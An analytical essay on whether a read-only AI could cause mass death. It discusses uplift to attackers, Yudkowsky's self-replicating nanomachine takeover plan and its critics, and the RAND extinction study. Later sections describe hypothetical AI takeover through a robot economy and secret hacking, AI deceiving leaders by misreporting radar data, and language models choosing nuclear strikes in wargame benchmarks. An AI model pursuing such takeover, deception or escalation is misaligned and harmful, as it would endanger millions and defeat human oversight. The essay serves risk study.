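The same model can be more useful to a biologist than to a novice. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert asks more precise questions and notices when an answer is wrong or incomplete, while a novice may not know what to ask next. This fits the June system card, in which users with more scientific expertise got better scientific work out of the model. An expert also already has the practical skill that the model can't supply. Explicit knowledge from a neighbouring field is often what she lacks, and a language model can provide that.

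Novices have more to learn than experts, so AI could multiply their chance of success by more while adding fewer percentage points to it. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises an expert's chance of completing a harmful project from 20 per cent to 30 per cent, and a novice's from 0.01 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The novice's chance has grown tenfold and the expert's only by half, but the expert's has risen by ten percentage points and the novice's by less than a tenth of one. A claim of "tenfold uplift" therefore means little without the starting chance.

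The number of people who try also matters. With those figures, AI would add 0.5 expected successes if five experts tried and 0.9 if a thousand novices did, so novices could account for more of the added danger even though almost all of them would fail. The world has far more novices than experts, but nobody knows how many of either would try to kill millions of people.

### From uplift to the chance of a catastrophe

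Suppose 100 people or groups each year try to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is then about 0.1 per cent. The table shows how different amounts of uplift would change that chance, assuming the attempts are independent and everyone gets the same uplift.

| Uplift | Chance per attempt | Chance per year | Chance over 50 years |
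|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1.4 times | 1.4 in 100,000 | 0.14% | 6.8% |
| 2.62 times | 2.62 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 12% |
| 10 times | 10 in 100,000 | 1% | 39% |

The starting figures are invented, and only the 1.4 and the 2.62 come from an experiment. Even those describe success at a single laboratory task, which is very different from killing millions of people. Still, the table shows why an uplift that looks unimpressive in a trial could matter. An increase in the annual risk from 0.1 to 0.14 per cent would hardly be noticeable in anyone's lifetime, but if a catastrophe killed five million people, it would cause an average of 2,000 more deaths a year.

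An attacker's chance of success is *k* × *m*, where *k* is the chance that he gets the knowledge he needs and *m* is the chance that everything else then works, including materials, manual skill and secrecy. Perfect advice can raise *k* only to 1, so if *m* stays the same, the uplift can't exceed 1/*k*. If a lack of knowledge defeats half of all attackers, perfect advice can at most double the danger. For a tenfold uplift, a lack of knowledge would have to defeat nine in ten attackers, and the AI would have to remove that obstacle completely.

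Good advice might also raise *m*, for instance by steering an attacker towards a plan within his abilities, so the limit is not strict. But if *m* is zero because nobody can get some essential material, advice makes no difference.

AI could also change the number of attempts. If it made mass murder look achievable to people who had only fantasized about it, and 200 tried each year instead of 100, the danger would double even if nobody's chance of success improved. An honest answer could instead deter an amateur by making clear that he has no realistic chance of succeeding.

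The well-resourced groups in Anthropic's warning are few, but each starts with a much better chance of success, so even a small uplift could matter. Most of them are governments, however, which usually want weapons they can control and have little use for a disease that would spread to their own people. The worst case is a group with a government's resources and a wish for mass death. Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death and had more money than most terrorists, but it had no expert adviser that would answer any question.

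## Nanomachines and the limits of design without experiment

Good advice is of little use to someone who wants to kill millions of people but can't get the means to do it. The most ambitious version of the means premise is that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, could invent them. It would read published research, design a microscopic machine that copies itself, and have people assemble the first one without knowing what it was.

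Yudkowsky (2008) described such a plan in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an academic book on global catastrophes. The AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, orders them from commercial laboratories, and finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside. That machine builds a better one, and so on, until the AI has machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take about a week, or about 19,000 years of thinking time for a mind running a million times faster than a human one. He acknowledged that the plan was just one he had thought up, and suggested that he might think of a better one with that much time.

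Yudkowsky extended the story in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In this version, the machines live on sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He prefers nanomachines to a disease as the example because an AI that killed everyone would need something to replace the people who keep its computers running.

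### Four links

The scenario is a chain of four claims, and read-only access affects each of them differently.

| Link | Claim | Who has to act outside the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Published knowledge is enough to design a first machine that works | Nobody |
| Order | Somebody makes or supplies the parts | The AI, if it has write access, or else a user |
| Assembly | A person combines the parts and the machine works | A human intermediary |
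| Replication | The first machine leads to others that copy themselves outside a laboratory | Whoever passes instructions to the first machine |

Yudkowsky's AI sends emails and pays people, so it is in arrangement D. An AI in arrangement B would have to work through its users. It might give a disguised design to a biochemist who had asked for a new enzyme. She would need very little persuasion to order the parts and mix them, since she already wanted the enzyme. But the design would have to do its hidden job under whatever conditions she chose, and somebody would then have to pass the AI's instructions to the resulting machine. A user who did that for weeks would probably become suspicious about what he was building.

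A few drops of liquid containing nanomachines could cause a catastrophe if the machines replicated. Without replication, the plan would yield only as many machines as people could make. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so it would take about 10¹⁸ machines of that size to weigh a tonne. A single machine could produce that many in 60 doublings (2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸), or two months at one doubling a day. Real bacteria can double far faster than that, but their growth is limited because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. A machine would have to overcome such limits as well as copy itself.

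### Drexler's nanofactory

The idea of building things molecule by molecule comes largely from Drexler. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes his proposed *nanofactory*, a programmable machine the size of a desktop or larger. It would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon and nitrogen. Its vast numbers of tiny devices, with motors and gearboxes, would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in a set order, following a data file as a 3D printer does. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid until they happen to meet, which gives the chemist much less control.

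A nanofactory on a desk is very different from a machine that works in the open air. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned about "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news report on one of his papers, he later held that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines and could be inherently safe. So even if someone built everything Drexler proposed, the last link in Yudkowsky's chain would still require self-replicating machines that work in the open air. An AI with a harmful aim might design such machines on purpose.

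Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought the whole approach was physically impossible. *Drexler Smalley Debate* traces his objections to an article he published in *Scientific American* in September 2001. His "fat fingers" problem is that a tool for handling atoms is made of atoms too, so there isn't room for all the fingers the job would need. His "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom may bond to the tool and not come off. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who worked on Drexler's idea, answered in their book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that both objections concern *mechanosynthesis* (using mechanical force to put molecules together), not self-replication.

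They are right about the logic, since a bacterium replicates without fingers. Smalley also held, in a passage quoted at the start of the forum post *grey goo is unlikely*, that controlling atoms would take "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes exist, so his claim allows for molecular machines that resemble living things. It counts much more against machines made of diamond than against the protein machine at the start of Yudkowsky's chain.

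### Ten months on diamond

Freitas and Merkle also led an attempt to build a nanofactory along these lines. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, investigated what became of it. The project began in the early 2000s, and its members chose to work with diamond and related cage-like carbon molecules because these materials are so strong. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis, use it to assemble complex structures, run many such assemblies in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory that could make another nanofactory. They expected to finish every step but the last by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

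The project produced about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, all of them theoretical or computational as far as titotal could tell. One simulated the most basic operation, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to bond to the pair to carry it, which titotal compares to laying bricks with a hand glued to each brick. When the tool pulled away, it tended to take the carbon with it because that required less energy than leaving it behind. A germanium-tipped version failed to deposit its atoms four times in five, and a silicon version failed every time. The tools would also have ruined one another if they touched, which is a serious problem for a factory that needs huge numbers of them.

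A later paper claimed that in a more advanced simulation the germanium tool deposited its atoms every time. titotal thought this unlikely, though he did not feel able to judge the claim properly. The disagreement is useful evidence because specialists simulating the placement of two atoms got a success rate of 20 per cent with one method and 100 per cent with another, and only an experiment could show which was right.

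Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham. It started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. Moriarty told titotal that much of the trouble came from the microscope's tip, which has to be atomically sharp. When the tip is damaged on silicon, researchers can often repair it by pushing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team then moved to silicon and had more success, including making a tiny switch that it could flip by mechanical force. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

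Some work continued elsewhere, and a reader of the investigation counted two or perhaps three private companies pursuing mechanosynthesis in 2023. Moriarty judged that year that nobody had yet used a scanning probe, the kind of instrument his team worked with, to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. IBM researchers had spelled out their company's initials in xenon atoms 33 years earlier, but they did it by sliding the atoms across a surface, which is much easier than picking them up and putting them down. titotal guessed that, at the existing pace of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts had been far more hopeful, and in 1999 Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010 at the latest.

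This history is weaker evidence about a superintelligence than about human forecasters. A small, underfunded project tried one very difficult material, and an AI could choose another. Other branches of the field have done better. Chemists have built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and puts it down, and biologists fold DNA into boxes and flasks. But the ten months on diamond show what kind of obstacle stops such projects. The problem with the tip was a practical one that people usually discover by trying.

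### Thinking and calendar time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this into a general objection in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*. He quotes a version of the protein scenario and argues that it confuses intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that any problem can be solved by thinking hard enough about it. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading every paper ever written, he argues, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Somebody has to do the experiments, and cells grow at their own speed however fast the experimenter thinks. Simulations still require experiments, since people have to check them against the real thing.

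A defender of the scenario can reply that nanomachines obey laws of physics that are already known, unlike ageing, whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. An AI could then calculate how any design would behave. The trouble is the size of the calculation. Suppose we divide a small region of space into ten points in each direction. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, which together make the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, and an exact description must cover every combination of their positions:

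1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴,

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations, which trade accuracy for speed. Suppose a rough method takes one minute for 100 electrons and its running time grows with the cube of their number, while a better method takes 100 minutes and grows with the fourth power. (These are typical growth rates for methods that physicists use, though the starting times are only illustrative.)

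| Electrons | Rough method | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A small protein has several thousand electrons. With the better method, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about 5.6 times as many electrons (1,000 to the power of ¼) in the same time. Scientists simulate whole proteins with cruder methods, which mostly don't follow individual electrons and so leave out much of the chemistry. An AI might find much better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they can get, and titotal doubts that advances in theory will ever make experiments unnecessary.

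Yudkowsky's favourite answer is protein folding. Critics used to tell him that even a superintelligence couldn't predict a protein's folded shape without computers the size of planets. Then AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that is nowhere near superintelligent, learned to predict the shapes of most proteins very well. It found patterns in a large collection of known structures instead of simulating the physics, which let it skip most of the calculation. The critics had assumed that the slow calculation was the only way to get the answer. Their mistake seriously weakens the argument that a problem is unsolvable because its equations are.

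But AlphaFold needed that collection, which experimenters had built up over decades. There is no similar collection for machines that nobody has made. Predicting how a protein will behave among thousands of others in a beaker also takes much more than knowing its shape. An engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time it is switched on, because other people have already tested every part and published how each one behaves. Nanomachines have no catalogue of tested parts, and unrelated experiments in other fields would not supply one.

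### How little data might be enough

A more capable mind should need less evidence than we do. According to MIRI's list, one bit of new information can in theory rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Forty well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one design from a trillion equally likely ones (2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²). The scientific literature contains far more than 40 bits, so on this view human scientists may have worked out only a small part of what it implies.

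*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, describes a study in which half of the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They could do this only because they had seen pictures of him before. Someone who had not could never learn his name from the 42 squares, however long they looked. Forty bits are enough only if they bear on the question, and a measurement that nobody has made provides no bits.

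The reply's historical examples are better. The ancient Greeks and Egyptians had everything needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses existed for well over two thousand years before anyone used them to discover cells. Evidently, useful inventions can go unmade for centuries because nobody combines what is already available, and there are probably some like that today. But a Greek who thought of the hot-air balloon could have tested a small one over a fire the same day and tried again if it burned.

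Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and *Think Twice* accepts that science needs experiments. But *Think Twice* argues that an AI could run experiments faster, run many at once, and choose them so well that it would learn from ten what we learn from a thousand. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether the work would take days or decades. A slow plan could still end in catastrophe, but each experiment would need somebody to carry it out and would give others a chance to notice. In Yudkowsky's one-week scenario, there would be hardly anything to notice until it was too late.

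### Twenty untested steps

A simple calculation shows how much depends on testing. Suppose a design involves 20 steps, every one of which must work, and the AI predicts each with 90 per cent reliability. If the steps are independent and nobody tests anything along the way, the chance that all 20 work is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or 12 per cent. At 99 per cent reliability, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. The last column below shows what happens if somebody can test each step and repeat it until it works.

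| Reliability of each step | Chance that 20 untested steps all work | Average number of trials with testing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About one in a million | 40 |
| 90% | 12% | 22 |
| 99% | 82% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 20 |

A small chance of error at each step compounds into a large chance of failure unless the designer can test each step and try again after an error. A designer who is right half the time at each step would almost certainly fail to build the machine without testing, but would need only 40 trials on average if somebody reported the results. At one trial a week, that is about nine months, much longer than Yudkowsky's week and much shorter than titotal's 60 years.

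Nobody knows how many steps a nanomachine would involve or how reliably a superintelligence could predict them. If there are 100 independent steps and the AI predicts each with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that everything works without testing is only 37 per cent. That figure could be too high or too low, because the steps may not be independent. Every step that uses a particular type of bond will work if the AI has understood how that bond behaves, but all of them will fail if it hasn't, and repeating the trial won't help.

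A designer can also make each step more reliable. Trying two independent designs for a step, each 90 per cent reliable, leaves a 1 per cent chance that both fail, which raises the overall chance of success for 20 steps from 12 to 82 per cent. In a draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) points out that civil engineers need to find only one bridge design that they are sure will hold a 30-ton lorry, and don't have to predict whether an arbitrary structure would. They can also make the bridge stronger than the calculation requires. An AI could likewise avoid designs that it found hard to predict. This is the best reply to the argument from computation, which concerns the difficulty of predicting an arbitrary material.

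Relying on safety margins and predictable designs works less well in a new field. Bridge engineers know how large a safety margin to allow because of earlier collapses, and they know which designs are predictable because people have built similar ones. The strategy also assumes that some design is both predictable and powerful enough. An AI that kept to well-understood proteins might confidently predict a useful enzyme but still have no predictable way to get from there to a machine that survives in the open air.

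Yudkowsky accepts part of the objection. He notes in his 2022 list that letting an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI that succeeded would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere to a problem it had never practised. He expects a sufficiently intelligent system to do this. The calculation can't show that he is wrong, but it does mean he is making a large assumption, that the system would be something like 99 per cent reliable at every step without any practice in the field.

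### What biology proves

Living things show that molecular machines are possible. If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* cites the ribosome, a structure inside every cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions and is in effect a programmable factory about a forty-thousandth of a millimetre across. Algae copy themselves using sunlight, water, air and a few minerals, which shows that self-replicating machines can run on such simple inputs.

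Yudkowsky also argues that evolution has explored only a small part of what is possible. It changes organisms a little at a time, so it tends to find proteins that are held together by weak forces and still work after a small change. There may be stronger structures that no series of small improvements leads to, but that an intelligent designer could reach by changing many things at once. This seems plausible, but if most small changes to a strong structure ruin it, a designer who gets a few details wrong will also end up with something that doesn't work. The designs that evolution couldn't reach may therefore be the ones that require the most accurate predictions.

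The proof from biology shows that replicators can exist, but not that anyone can design one from scratch without testing it, or that a designed one would outcompete organisms that have evolved for billions of years. In the exchange below his investigation, titotal gave a chance of more than 95 per cent that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria and viruses is possible, and between 0 and 10 per cent for a diamond nanofactory.

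Daniel Kokotajlo, the other party to that exchange, forecasts the development of AI. He thought the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could work the problem out in a few years, not how mechanosynthesis had gone so far. He made what he called a wild guess of a 50 per cent chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory, but only about 5 per cent for one made of diamond. When titotal objected that human laboratories work at a human pace, Kokotajlo answered that the humans would serve merely as the AIs' hands, and that such AIs could build an automated laboratory within a year or two. But he was assuming that the AIs had "an obedient human nation of servants", which an AI in arrangement B does not have. His estimate concerns what AIs could build once they were already in charge of a country, so it offers little support for the claim that reading and answering would be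 enough to start with.

### Experiments by other people

An AI could get its experiments done without a nation's help if ordinary researchers ran them for their own reasons. Chemists and biologists already ask chatbots what to try next. A read-only AI could suggest experiments to thousands of them and learn the results when they came back with questions or published their papers. Each experiment could be legitimate research.

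This would be a slow and unreliable way to run a research programme. In arrangement B, the AI sees a new paper only when its owners refresh the stored copy, and many chatbots carry nothing over from one user's conversation to another's. Researchers also choose their own topics, and few would spend months on the molecular parts the AI needed unless those parts had some other use. But useful molecular machines would attract much legitimate research. After twenty years of it, there might be a public catalogue of tested parts, and the number of untested steps in a harmful design might have fallen from 20 to 3. The argument that design without experiment would fail is therefore strongest today and will weaken as other people do the experiments.

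Results from 2025 give a rough idea of how well AI systems design living things without testing. In September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had written complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The researchers tested about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. At that rate, roughly one in 20, somebody would have to test about 13 designs for an even chance that at least one worked.

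Both sides can use this result. A single mistake in a genome can be fatal, and 16 successes would have seemed extraordinary a few years earlier. But about 95 per cent of the designs failed, which matters as much for Yudkowsky's chain. The models had learned from a huge number of natural genomes, and the researchers guided them with a natural phage that biologists have studied for decades. A designer of new machines would have far less help. The phage also relies on the bacterium it infects for the ribosomes and energy it needs to copy itself, so the most difficult machinery already existed. If a new kind of machine had the same one-in-20 chance at each of just two successive steps, an untested design would work about once in 400 attempts.

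Automation has made testing faster. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the model GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 small reactions, which Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran in six rounds. The experiments aimed to make a protein more cheaply, and they cut the cost by 40 per cent. Kelly's critics were right that machines can run many experiments at once. But the model was adjusting a well-known process towards a target that a machine could measure. It still needed the results of each round to plan the next, and people still had to handle the materials.

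The AI in that arrangement was no longer information-only, because its instructions controlled laboratory equipment. A company could prevent this by limiting its model to reading and answering, but a user with an account at such a laboratory could still copy the model's design into an order form. The user would then be the human intermediary for one step instead of hundreds, and the laboratory's staff would be best placed to notice something odd.

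Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes say that the nanomachines were only an illustration, and that an AI that found one path blocked would choose another, just as a much stronger chess player will win even if nobody can predict the moves. They are right that disproving one plan doesn't disprove them all. But people offered this plan for years as a lower bound, something a superintelligence could certainly do, and it is reasonable to become less confident in a general claim when its best-known example turns out to need several undiscovered technologies. The chess player also wins by legal moves with pieces that are already on the board. An AI confined to reading and answering would be in the same position if the means of killing millions already existed and it could induce people to use them.

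## Weapons, factories and what extinction would require

The means of killing millions of people already exist. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the chemical industry makes some products by the hundred million tonnes. An AI that could get people to misuse these weapons or chemicals would not have to invent anything. The danger would depend on how much harm the weapons or chemicals could do, and on how much of the work people would do for an AI that only reads and answers.

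The American research organisation RAND studied the most extreme case, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published in May 2025. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. The collapse of civilisation did not count as success if anyone survived.

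### Three ways to kill everyone

The RAND team concluded that even if an AI somehow launched every warhead in the world, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (a long cooling caused by smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight). Such a war could kill most people, but people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the warheads to hit them all. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

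Pathogens came closer. With 8.1 billion people in the world, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave

8,100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 810,000

people alive. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of humanity.

The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come near 100 per cent lethality. If three diseases each independently spared one person in a hundred, only one person in a million would survive, or about 8,100 people. But survival would not be independent, because the crew of a remote polar station that escaped one disease because no ship had called would escape the other two for the same reason. Communities would also isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. Vermeer calls this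 the key limitation.

Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Making 300 megatons over 20 years would mean producing about 41,000 tonnes a day. International monitors would have to miss or misunderstand this production for long enough for the plan to succeed.

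In the report passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but on pathogens they wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". They called the gases "a true extinction threat" that might refute their hypothesis, although they could not say how an AI would bring it about. They also warned that an attacker might combine methods. A disease might not need to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where survivors had gathered, and the few people left might not survive the next natural disaster.

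### Four requirements

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. The table compares them with what an AI has in arrangement B, where it reads a stored copy of the web and answers people.

| Requirement | An AI in arrangement B |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Could have it, since limits on access do not affect aims |
| Control of key physical systems | Lacks it by definition |
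| The ability to persuade people and to hide what it is doing | Has it in part, through conversations that its operator can record |
| The ability to keep going without human upkeep | Lacks it |

The team assumed the AI's aim, so their work gives no evidence about how likely an AI is to have it. The persuasion experiments with petitions and donations involved small favours, whereas the gas plan would need large numbers of people to run chemical plants for years without asking what the product was for.

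An AI in arrangement B lacks two abilities, and these gaps are more serious. It can't start a factory or launch a missile, and it can't maintain its own hardware. If most people died, the power stations would stop and its servers would shut down. This would be a problem even for an AI that didn't care about its own survival, because extinction would require someone or something to reach isolated communities after society had collapsed. People could supply both abilities by connecting the AI to factories and building robots to maintain its hardware, but then it would no longer be an information-only AI.

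A group of people who wanted extinction could instead use the AI's answers and do everything themselves. They would have to keep working as their own supplies of food, fuel and medicine ran out, and they would die too if they succeeded. Probably few people would join such a group or stay in it.

### Control before killing

Some critics of the RAND study object that an AI would not begin by trying to kill everyone, since conquerors usually take control first. When German aircraft bombed Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI in control of humanity could take as long as it liked to cause extinction and use any method it chose, so isolated communities could not simply wait for the danger to pass.

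This is a good objection to drawing any conclusion from how many people survive a single attack. It also weakens the requirement that the AI manage without human upkeep, because an AI in control could order people to build the machines that would replace them. But it leaves open how the AI would gain control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb another city, and most of them expected to live if they gave in. An AI that only answers questions has no army, and people who expected it to kill them eventually would have little reason to surrender.

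The critics also object that the RAND team considered only three methods, when a much more intelligent AI might think of a fourth. No study can rule this out, but the requirements for physical control and upkeep don't depend much on the method. Any weapon needs somebody or something to make and use it, and an AI that intends to outlast humanity needs working hardware afterwards.

### Robots instead of nanomachines

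Nanomachines that copied themselves would meet both requirements, which is part of their appeal in stories about extinction. According to one argument, an AI could also meet them with ordinary robots. It would need machines that could generate power, make computer chips and build more machines without human help. Nanomachines would do this faster and less visibly, but the task doesn't require machines that small.

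The argument assumes that nanotechnology does not work and that no AI is vastly more intelligent than people. The AI first takes over one country, perhaps as the secret adviser of a politician who wins an election. It then has the country build an economy that runs on robots. Finally, it attacks everyone else with several engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

An AI in arrangement B could attempt the first step, because advising a politician takes only words. The plan is most likely to fail at the second step. The robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the present world economy, and the argument's timeline of perhaps a year seems far too optimistic. Other countries would see the factories going up, and some have their own nuclear weapons.

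People who discuss this scenario disagree about how few robots would be enough. Some think a handful of robots with solar panels could salvage parts from an empty world and gradually build more. Others reply that machines built from scrap would be less precise with each generation, and that making chips requires extremely complicated supply chains. Still others respond that these supply chains are complicated because companies want to make chips cheaply and in large numbers, and that an AI that could wait might use slower and simpler methods. This seems right, but nobody has shown that any small group of machines can make its own replacements from raw materials.

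Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* cites physical limits of this kind as one reason to think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. It also argues that researchers could reduce the danger at several natural checkpoints. The factories are a good example, provided the people who see them understand what they are for.

They might not understand if the factories were profitable. In another account of how ordinary weapons could be enough, a company does not really understand its AI but follows its advice because doing so keeps the company ahead of its competitors. The AI secretly hacks and takes over rival companies' systems, or comes to an agreement with them. It also persuades one company to make useful robots, which businesses and armies buy because those that refuse fall behind. After some years, perhaps as many as twenty, machines do all the essential work. The AI can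 then kill people with drones and a virus, which is easy compared with automating the economy.

An AI in command of the world's armies and factories would not need nanomachines, but people would have had to give it that command, and the hacking requires write access from early on. So the account is mainly a warning that an arrangement like B may not last, because the people who run a very useful adviser will be tempted to let it act on its own advice. It is much weaker evidence about what the adviser could do while it was only answering questions.

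### When millions of deaths are enough

Human extinction would be difficult to cause, largely because the last few thousand people would be hard to kill. A disaster that killed five million people would leave more than 99.9 per cent of humanity alive, and an AI would need much less to cause it.

To cause a catastrophe short of extinction, an AI would not need to survive without human upkeep, because plenty of people would be left to run the power stations. It also would not need to aim for extinction or any other harm. The RAND team concluded that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but a war can start by mistake. Somebody would still have to control the physical systems, though people already control nuclear weapons. Concealment would matter less too, since a crisis may last only a few days and an AI that contributes to one by mistake has nothing to hide.

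The AI would still need to influence people who have the means of mass killing, such as an attacker who wants help with a pathogen, or a head of government whom bad advice could mislead into ordering a nuclear strike.

The Sociable's summary of the RAND report gives three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government might deliberately include AI in its decisions, an AI might deceive the people who decide, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The last requires write access. Deception can be "soft", such as messages that convince leaders an enemy is about to attack, or "hard", such as falsified technical data. An AI in arrangement B could attempt the soft kind in conversation. If officers relied on it to summarise radar or satellite readings, it could also manage something like the hard kind by misreporting them, without touching the sensors.

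False information from a machine has already brought the world close to nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had no aims and controlled no weapons, so the danger came entirely from what people might have done with its report.

### How AI systems behave in simulated crises

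*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise keeps an AI away from the launch controls, but leaders and their staff can still ask one for advice. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that such systems already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

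In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew of the change.

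King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser step that a simulated accident escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

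GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. If time pressure was the cause, a model that seemed restrained in ordinary tests might give very different advice in a real crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related point that speed, usually counted as a strength of AI, can be a drawback in a crisis, when leaders often need to slow things down so that tempers can cool.

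Payne's games show how models play when they have a rival to beat and a nuclear war has no real consequences for them. Advising a leader is a different task, and a study by Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, came closer to testing it. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or conflict that might escalate. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences that stressed the threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. This produced 9,514 prompts, which eight models each answered five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

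In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended the threat of nuclear force, not its use. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

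The gap between under 2 per cent and Payne's 64 to 86 per cent arises partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, its chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 per cent. The rest of the gap probably arises because the models in Payne's games were trying to win against an opponent that also escalated. A leader in a long crisis would consult an adviser many times, so a low rate per answer is only partly reassuring. Threats are also a concern, because in Payne's games they more often led the other side to escalate than to give way.

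The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked twice could get a nuclear threat and then something much milder, and might pass on whichever answer he preferred. This inconsistency is little evidence of a hidden plan, since steering a leader over many conversations would take steadier advice, but it makes an accidental disaster easier to imagine.

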